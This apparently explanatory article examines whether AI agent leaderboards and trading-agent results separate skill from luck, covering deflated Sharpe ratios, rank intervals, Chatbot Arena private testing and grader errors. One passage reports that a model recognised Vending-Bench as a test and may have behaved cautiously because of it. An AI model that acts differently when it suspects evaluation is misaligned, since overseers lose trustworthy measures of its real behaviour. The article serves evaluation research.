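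Wang then tested the agents' individual trades, which far outnumber the runs. For each purchase or sale, a program swapped in a random company from the same sector on the same day, and repeated this 1,000 times. An agent with no skill should average the 50th percentile of these random versions, and the agents averaged the 54th. Seven runs were above the 95th percentile, but six were below the 5th. The agents also preferred companies with good news, yet two models earned about as much when they traded without headlines as when they had them.

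A backtest can also contain systematic errors if it gets the timing of news wrong or if the agent remembers the period from its training data. Wang tried a simple rule that bought shares after good company announcements and bet against them after bad ones. It earned 0.32% per trade when the backtest matched headlines to prices by date, because it could then trade at the 4 p.m. close on news published that evening. With the correct times and trading at the next open, it lost 0.07%. To measure memory, GPT-5.6 Luna was asked to guess how individual shares had moved in 2022 without any data. Its guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with the real movements, compared with 0.25 for movements after its training data ended. In this study the memory didn't seem to improve its trading, but that may not hold for other agents.

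The results apply to small and mid-sized models that read public information and had no tools. A stronger model, or an agent with private data, could do better. But its developer would have to show alpha, because a rising market can produce a good return without skill.

### A benchmark that reports profitable agents

*When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) concludes the opposite, that such agents can consistently outperform buy-and-hold, the strategy of buying an asset and keeping it. Its benchmark, Agent Market Arena, ran live in August and September 2025. It combined four agent designs with five language models, and each of the 20 combinations traded two stocks and two cryptocurrencies once a day.

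A count from the published results gives a different picture.

| Asset | Buy-and-hold return | Combinations that earned more |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 46.9% | 0 of 20 |
| Ethereum | 18.6% | 5 of 20 |
| Bitcoin | 0.7% | 2 of 20 |
| BioMarin | −6.9% | 16 of 20 |

Most agents beat buy-and-hold only on BioMarin, the one asset that fell. Any agent that stays partly out of a falling share will beat buy-and-hold, so low exposure explains the pattern at least as well as skill does. All five successes on Ethereum came from one design, HedgeFundAgent, which had identical results with all five models on every asset. Returns that match to two decimal places suggest that the choice of model had no effect on the trades, though Qian and colleagues see the match as a sign of robustness. The five successes should count as one result.

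The paper's main example is an agent using GPT-4.1 to trade Tesla, which had a Sharpe ratio of 6.47, against 6.00 for buy-and-hold. The agent returned 40.8%, less than buy-and-hold, but with smaller swings. Over two months, each ratio has a standard error of about 2.5. Some of that error cancels when the two are compared, because both traded the same share. But even if their daily returns had a correlation of 0.9, the difference of 0.47 would have a standard error of about 1.1.

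The benchmark avoids the problem of memory by having agents trade live, which is an advantage over most backtests. But it covers a single two-month period and doesn't adjust for exposure or repeat the runs, so Wang's objection still applies.

### How orders are filled

A backtest also has to assume how quickly each order goes through and at what price. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (Xue, 2026) tested how much these assumptions matter by running twelve strategies, five of them based on language models, on the same artificial price histories. In the ideal setting, every order went through immediately at the closing price. The default setting added a delay, partly filled orders and each order's effect on the price.

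The study compared rankings by Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The ideal and default rankings had a tau of 0.82 in calm markets but only 0.21 in volatile markets, where about 26 of the 66 pairs of strategies were in opposite order. All five language models ranked between sixth and tenth in the ideal setting, behind a strategy that chose its holdings at random. In the default setting, four of them ranked in the top five.

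This doesn't show that realistic trading conditions favour language models. The strategies' scores were close together, and each run had only 12 returns from which to estimate risk. The 95% intervals for tau were also wide (0.00–0.52 for volatile markets and 0.48–0.94 for calm ones). Rankings by total return changed less, with a tau of 0.70 in volatile markets, because a delayed order can change the measured risk a lot without changing the final balance much. In a similar test with ten assets instead of two, the tau for Sharpe rankings was 0.85, up from 0.24. A tester should therefore check a ranking under several reasonable assumptions, especially if the record is short and covers few assets.

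### Testing a trading agent

A sensible test begins with random traders, as in Ross's simulation. They need to trade the same assets over the same dates, with the same costs and about the same amount of activity as the agent. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) shows why matching the amount of activity matters. It replayed four events from the prediction market Kalshi, with $1,000 for each.

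| Agent | Profit or loss | Contracts traded | Per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule based on recent prices | +$66.68 | 714 | +9.3 cents |
| Random trader | −$5.13 | 83 | −6.2 cents |
| GPT-4.1 nano | −$110.62 | 2,077 | −5.3 cents |

The random trader lost far less than the language model, mainly because it hardly traded. The two lost about the same amount per contract. The simple rule made 96% of its profit on one Bitcoin event, so four events are far too few to show that it works.

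The tester then estimates the agent's exposures and reports its alpha with a standard error. It also helps to swap each holding for a random one from the same sector, as Wang did, because this keeps the agent's level of investment the same and tests only its choice of holdings.

Repeating runs and testing in different periods address separate kinds of luck. A 5.2-point average gap between runs implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points for a single run. By the earlier formula, five runs per model would usually be enough to detect a gap of 8.7 points, but detecting a gap of 2 points would take more than 80 runs per model. All those runs would share one market history, so they can't show whether the better model would also win in another year.

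One month of returns is almost useless for separating skill from luck. In *EvolveTrade* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026), buying and holding the same 15 large US shares had a Sharpe ratio of −0.44 in April 2025 and 8.35 that September. Even that difference is less than two standard errors. The paper's own agent, which rewrites its instructions as it trades, scored 8.43 in September with one model, nearly the same as buying and holding the shares without an agent.

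The last step is to correct for the number of strategies tried. The best of many strategies looks better than it is, as does the best of many settings tried in reinforcement learning. If a developer tests 100 unskilled versions of an agent on one year of data, the best will have a Sharpe ratio of about 2.5 on average.

The deflated Sharpe ratio, which David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed in 2014, corrects for this:

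deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ((S − S₀) / standard error of S)

S₀ = d × [0.42 × z(1 − 1/N) + 0.58 × z(1 − 1/(2.72N))]

S is the best strategy's Sharpe ratio, N is the number of independent strategies tried, and d is the standard deviation of their Sharpe ratios. S₀ is the score we would expect the best of them to get by luck. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and z is the inverse of Φ. The full version also adjusts the standard error for lopsided returns and extreme days.

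If the best of 100 versions of an agent has a Sharpe ratio of 2.0, S₀, the ratio expected of the best version by luck alone, is 2.5, and the deflated Sharpe ratio is about 0.3. A deflated ratio above 0.95 would be good evidence of skill. Without the correction for picking the best of 100, the same result would be two standard errors above zero and would look significant. In a contest between six unskilled agents over 17 days, the size and length of Alpha Arena, S₀ is about 6.

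The correction works only if the developer counts every version, including the abandoned ones. Near-copies count for less than fully separate strategies, so the developer usually has to estimate N.

### A simulated vending machine

A simulated business avoids the problem of a single market history, because the tester can run the same year again. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, an agent runs a vending machine. Petersson (2025) found large differences between runs of the original version. Even models that usually made a profit had runs in which they forgot orders or misread delivery schedules, and they rarely recovered.

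The current version gives the agent $500 and one simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, it adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund requests, and scores agents by their final bank balance, averaged over five runs. These were the top five on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard in September 2026.

| Model | Average balance | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
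| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | ± $1,604 |

Astra's lead of $4,333 over Opus 5 is about four standard errors if the margins are standard deviations between runs, but fewer than two if they are already standard errors, which would make the lead less convincing. The order of the two Claude models is uncertain either way.

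Later that month, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported six runs for each of three new models. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. According to the post, this was the first time a Grok model had beaten the newest Claude Opus. But if the new models vary as much as their predecessors, Grok 4.7's $1,302 lead over Opus 5.5 is at most about 1.2 standard errors. When the three models competed at the same location in four further games, Opus 5.5 finished slightly ahead of Grok 4.7.

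Repeating the simulation doesn't help if an agent treats it as a test. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), it recognised the benchmark, remembered details from its paper, and suspected that suppliers and customers were part of the test. It also placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices. If it ordered cautiously because it suspected a test, its score may be a poor guide to how it would run a real shop.

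Andon Labs has since moved to real businesses. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five companies with $1,000 per company. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89 per company, even though it sold nothing, and it spent little on advertising. As with the random trader on Kalshi, low activity limited the losses, and an agent that spent nothing would have ranked first.

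## Which published rankings hold up

Readers can check how much of a ranking's order the published scores support, even though few can rerun the agents. The scores don't support the order in several rankings of Atari algorithms, poker-playing models and trading agents, but other leads are far too large to be due to luck.

### Overlapping error bars

Two agents' scores can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap. Many leaderboards show these intervals, and readers often treat overlap as a tie, which is too strict a test for a single comparison. Suppose two agents have independent scores, each with a standard error of 1.5 points. Each interval extends 2.9 points to either side, so the intervals overlap unless the scores are at least 5.9 points apart. But the difference between the scores has a standard error of 1.5 × √2 = 2.1 points, so a gap of 4.2 points is significant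 at the 5% level. If the agents attempted the same tasks and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, a gap of 2.9 points is enough.

The rule is too strict because it allows for one score being far too high while the other is far too low, which rarely happens when the errors are independent.

Intervals that don't overlap can also mislead when a reader scans a long table for the most striking gap. Ten agents form 45 pairs. If all ten are equally good and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one pair will differ "significantly" at the 5% level is about 60%.

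The Holm procedure corrects for this. An analyst sorts the p-values of all 45 comparisons and requires the smallest to be below 0.05/45, the next below 0.05/44, and so on, stopping at the first failure. The chance of one or more false claims in the table then stays below 5%. With a standard error of 1.5 points per agent, the first comparison needs a gap of about 6.9 points, which is more than the 5.9 at which two agents' confidence intervals stop overlapping.

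Holm's correction also misses many real differences. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared all 435 pairs of the top 30 entries on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 coding tasks. It found 194 significant differences without a correction and 41 with Holm's. If all 30 agents were equally good, only about 22 pairs would pass the uncorrected test, so most of the 194 differences are probably real. However, a reader can rely individually only on the 41 that remain significant after the correction.

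### From scores to possible ranks

The pairwise tests also give a range of possible ranks for each agent. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2024), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighbourhoods and Academic Achievement*, developed methods for this, and Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, describe free software that applies them. The calculation is simple once the tests are done:

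best possible rank = 1 + number of agents that are significantly better

worst possible rank = number of agents − number that are significantly worse

In this invented example, the difference between any two of five agents has a standard error of 2 points.

| Agent | Score | Significantly better agents | Significantly worse agents | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74 | None | D, E | 1–3 |
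| B | 72 | None | D, E | 1–3 |
| C | 70 | None | E | 1–4 |
| D | 66 | A, B | E | 3–4 |
| E | 60 | A, B, C, D | None | 5 |

A leads C by 4 points, or two standard errors. That difference would be significant if A and C were the only agents compared, but it is not significant after Holm's correction for ten pairs. The table therefore supports the claim that A, B or C is the best agent and E is the worst.

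The correction can be milder if the reader cares about only one agent, chosen before seeing the scores, because only comparisons with that agent matter. A reader of the whole table needs the stricter version, which gives 95% confidence that all the ranges are correct at once.

Ranges tend to widen as a table gets longer and its entries' scores get closer together. Mogstad and colleagues found that an international comparison of school systems identified the best and worst countries fairly reliably. A ranking of the 50 most populous US commuting zones by social mobility was also informative, but much less so when it was extended to every zone.

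Rank ranges based on resampling are unreliable when agents are equally good. This method resamples the tasks many times, ranks the agents each time, and reports the middle 95% of each agent's ranks. Two agents tied for first share ranks 1 and 2, so a correct range for each has to include both, but the resampled ranks cluster around whichever order luck produced. In simulations from *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), these ranges contained the true ranks 98% of the time without ties and only 66% of the time with them. Ranges from Holm-corrected tests contained the true ranks at least 98% of the time in both cases.

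Some leaderboards publish only one end of the range of possible ranks. According to *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)* (2024), Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, ranked each model at one plus the number of models that were statistically better. This is the best possible rank, so it favors models with little data. A new model with few votes has a wide interval, so few rivals are significantly better, and it can share a high rank with models whose strength is established by thousands of votes.

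### The leader's luck

The agent at the top of a ranking has usually had good luck. Suppose ten equally able agents take a test on which each score has a standard error of 1.5 points. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the leader scores on average 2.3 points above its true level. On average, it also beats the runner-up by 0.8 points and the last agent by 4.6.

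A confidence interval around the leader's score doesn't correct for the bias from picking the highest scorer, because it treats the agent as if someone had picked it in advance. A fresh test of the leader removes this bias, as it does for the best of many tuned settings. The bias is small when the best agent is far ahead of the others, since that agent would have come first even with average luck.

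### Private submissions to Chatbot Arena

Developers can create the same bias by testing many versions of a model and publishing the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies did this on Chatbot Arena, where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Between January and March 2025, Google tested 10 private versions, and Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4.

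To measure the effect of luck, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a small model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Judging by the published intervals, each score had a standard error of about 11 points, so the 17-point gap is only 1.1 times the standard error of the difference. Ordinary luck can therefore move a model several places in the ranking. If each score has a standard error of 11 points, publishing the better of two identical copies raises the expected score by about 6 points, and publishing the best of 27 raises it by about 22.

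LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect, putting the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. Luck alone could plausibly produce that gain, because 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents give a standard error of about 6 points. Singh and colleagues found larger gains in simulations, reporting about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Those figures depend on how much the versions are assumed to differ, and LMArena objects that the researchers chose this spread arbitrarily.

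The operators also argue that the bias quickly disappears as new users vote, but how quickly depends on whether the old votes still count. If a rating pools 3,000 votes from before the release with 2,000 new ones, 60% of the bias remains, or about 7 of the 11 points. Discarding the earlier votes would remove the bias immediately. Arena promised that if a developer tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would label the model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes.

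Part of the gain from private testing may reflect real differences between versions rather than luck. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap of about 2.2 standard errors. Choosing the better version improves the released model, at least as Arena's voters judge it, and the operators consider this a useful service. But it also favors companies that submit many versions over those that submit one. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score and cap the number of private versions, for example at three at a time. Several of them work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, but this doesn't weaken the argument for publishing every score.

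### The top ten on SWE-bench Verified

Two re-analyses in 2026 applied pairwise tests to SWE-bench Verified, whose maintainers publish each agent's result on each task. In Liu and colleagues' data, the top two agents each solved 396 of the 500 tasks. The top ten all solved the same 285 tasks and failed the same 51, so their results differed only on the other 164.

Liu and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks that one agent solved and the other didn't. For two agents ranked next to each other in the top 30, there were typically 61 such tasks. One agent would have to solve about 17 more of them than the other for the difference to be significant, but the typical gap was one task. None of the 29 neighboring pairs differed significantly. On the much larger original test set, with 2,294 tasks and a wider range of agents, 14 of 23 neighboring pairs did.

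Removing the tasks that every agent solves or every agent fails widens the spread of scores but does not sharpen the ranking. When Liu and colleagues kept only the 209 tasks that distinguished at least some of the top 20 agents, the spread of the top 30 grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points. McNemar's test still could not separate any neighboring agents, because it already ignores tasks on which two agents agree.

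Dong, Zhan and Hu (*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, 2026) reached the same conclusion using a later version of the leaderboard. They sorted agents into tiers, starting a new tier whenever an agent was significantly worse than the current tier's leader. In September 2024 the top ten spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers. By September 2026 the top ten spanned 3.6 points and formed a single tier, with no significant difference in any of the 45 pairs. The top ten on Terminal-Bench 2.0 also formed a single tier. Sharing a tier doesn't prove that agents are equally good, since the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 6.3 points or more.

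Errors in the benchmark's tests are larger than the score gaps between agents ranked next to each other. Stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions, and the rate ranged from 10.8% to 23.2% across agents. They reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighboring pairs that had not been tied. Deleting the same share of passing solutions at random reversed about as many pairs, so the original order of neighbors was mostly noise.

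Under the stricter tests, only five of the top 30 agents couldn't be separated from the leader, down from 23. *UTBoost* (2025) had earlier added tests to SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of tasks, with a smaller effect. The leader stayed first, though its score fell from 48.3% to 46.3%, and the agents in 30th and 31st place, which were only 0.7 points apart, swapped places.

### Credit for more than passing

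More tasks would help separate the leaders, but Liu and colleagues estimate that telling apart a typical pair of neighbors in the top ten would take about 26,000 tasks of the same kind. Dong and colleagues suggest getting more information from each task. A pass-or-fail test gives the same score to a program that barely beats a speed limit and one that runs ten times faster.

Their graded score compares a result with a baseline and a reference, such as an expert's solution:

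score = log(result / baseline) / log(reference / baseline)

The score can't go below 0 or above 3, and a solution that fails the validity check gets 0. If the reference runs four times as fast as the baseline, a program twice as fast as the baseline scores 0.5, and one 16 times as fast scores 2. The logarithm and the upper limit stop a few huge results from dominating the average.

The audit re-scored released runs from eight benchmarks, but only some of the benchmarks had recorded a suitable quantity. The table shows how many tiers the best agents formed on four of these.

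| Benchmark | Tiers with pass or fail | Tiers with graded credit |
|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune (faster numerical programs) | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (faster versions of real software) | 4 | 4 |
| MLE-bench (machine-learning contests) | 4 | 3 |

Graded credit helped most on ALE-Bench, where five models beat the median human on 39 of the 40 problems and pass-or-fail scoring had little left to measure. ALE-Bench's official score is already continuous and also gives three tiers, so the experiment shows what information pass-or-fail scoring would have lost. On MLE-bench, graded credit made the ranking coarser because a few extreme results added noise.

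Using a stricter standard was a poor substitute. When agents had to match the contest winner, the newer ALE-Bench models split into two tiers, but 89% of the older models scored zero on every problem.

Graded credit can't fix SWE-bench Verified in its present form. Dong and colleagues examined 30 of its tasks and found none whose tests measured a quantity, whereas 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 had such tests. Graded credit also changes the skill being measured. The agent that writes the fastest programs may not be the one that most often writes a correct one, so the pass rate is still the relevant score for a buyer who only needs working code.

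### A gap that the grader created

All these tests assume that the recorded results are right. Yangze Liu checked that assumption on two public leaderboards in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026). One was the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which Kapoor and Stroebl launched in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) with 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks.

In TAU-bench Airline, one of those benchmarks, an agent has to change flight bookings for a simulated customer. HAL ran nine models in two scaffolds, one written for the benchmark and one general-purpose. On the 41 tasks involving the booking database, the general-purpose scaffold scored 13 points lower. A reader could easily have concluded that general-purpose agents are much worse at specialized work.

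The grader runs only when a conversation formally ends. The general scaffold often sent the customer a closing message and quit, which didn't trigger that ending, so the grader checked only 51% of the general scaffold's conversations, against 98% for the specialized scaffold. HAL recorded the rest as failures. When Yangze Liu graded the missing conversations by the benchmark's rule, the general scaffold's success rate rose from 30% to 43% and the overall gap closed.

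Rerunning the agents would not have exposed this error, because about half of the new conversations would also have gone ungraded. The false gap was already about four standard errors with roughly 500 conversations per scaffold, assuming the conversations are independent.

Even after the correction, the general scaffold trailed with seven of the nine models, though often by only a few points. Much of its improvement came from tasks in which the right outcome was to leave the database unchanged, which an agent can pass by doing nothing. On tasks that required a change, its success rate rose only from 28% to 33%.

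The other leaderboard belongs to τ²-bench, a successor in which the simulated customer can also use tools. Its maintainers let users regrade old recordings with new code. For four files of telephone-support tasks, the new code did not recognize the type of agent and rebuilt the test without the customer's tools. The scores fell by 59 to 82 points, but the program printed them as normal results. A correct and announced update to the banking tasks had a smaller effect but moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

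HAL's maintainers confirmed the errors within five weeks and added warnings to the leaderboard. The published scores had not changed by early November 2026.

### A lead that sampling error cannot explain

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, such as product designs and animated advertisements. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported a best score of 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed a score of 41.3% for the company's new model, about twice the next best score in the table.

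The index has 240 projects, 230 of them private. All four percentages in Anthropic's table match whole numbers of projects out of 240, but two of them don't match any whole number out of 230, so the percentages are almost certainly out of 240. The last two columns below are calculated from that total.

| Agent | Score | Projects completed | Standard error (points) | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
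| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | 3.2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 | 2.6 | 2–4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 | 2.6 | 2–4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 | 2.5 | 2–4 |

If the scores are independent, Fable 5.2's 20-point lead over Opus 5.5 is almost five times its standard error of 4.1 points. A paired test would normally make the lead clearer. In the worst case, where the two agents never completed the same project, the lead would still be 3.9 standard errors under McNemar's test, which easily passes Holm's correction for six pairs. If all four agents were equally good, picking the best scorer would explain a lead of only a few points. The order of the other three agents could easily be luck.

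Differences in how the agents were run could still account for part of the lead. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that in an earlier round, Claude Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and the other new models had $50, because Fable 5 cost more per token. Scores also depend on the grading method. An automated judge scored Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, while human evaluators scored it at 8.3%, so comparing one agent's automated score with another's human score could create a gap half as large as Fable 5.2's lead.

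Mazeika and colleagues report that human evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time, but almost every project was a failure, which made agreement easy. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how consistently people judge agents that succeed on 20–40% of projects.

Fable 5's lead over the next model does not depend on the projects missing from its first test. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), US export controls interrupted that test after 218 of 240 projects, with a score of 16.1%. Counting the other 22 as failures would have lowered the score to 14.6%, still well above the next model's 8.3%.

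### What a table should publish

The most useful addition to any ranking is a file of each agent's result on each task in each run, because paired tests and ranges of ranks both depend on it. The other checks need a few more facts.

| What to publish | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| Number of tasks, runs per task, and attempts that failed to run or went ungraded | Whether the standard errors are right and whether missing results could change the order |
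| Model, scaffold, effort setting, budget and time limit | Whether the agents worked under the same conditions |
| Number of versions tested, with all their scores | How much of the leader's score may come from picking the best |
| Version of the tasks and grader, and every result that changed after a regrade | Whether old and new scores are comparable |
| Who or what graded the work, and how often graders disagreed | Whether grading errors are larger than the gaps |
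| Measurements behind each pass or fail, such as running time | Whether tied agents differ in quality |

Testers could publish most of this information with almost no extra work, because they already have it. Yangze Liu notes that an entry reading "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%" would have warned readers about HAL's false gap. SWE-bench's maintainers already publish results for every task, which made both re-analyses possible. But Liu and colleagues found that only 61 of the 134 entries on SWE-bench Verified named a single identifiable model, so readers can't tell from the labels which model produced the score for more than half of the entries.
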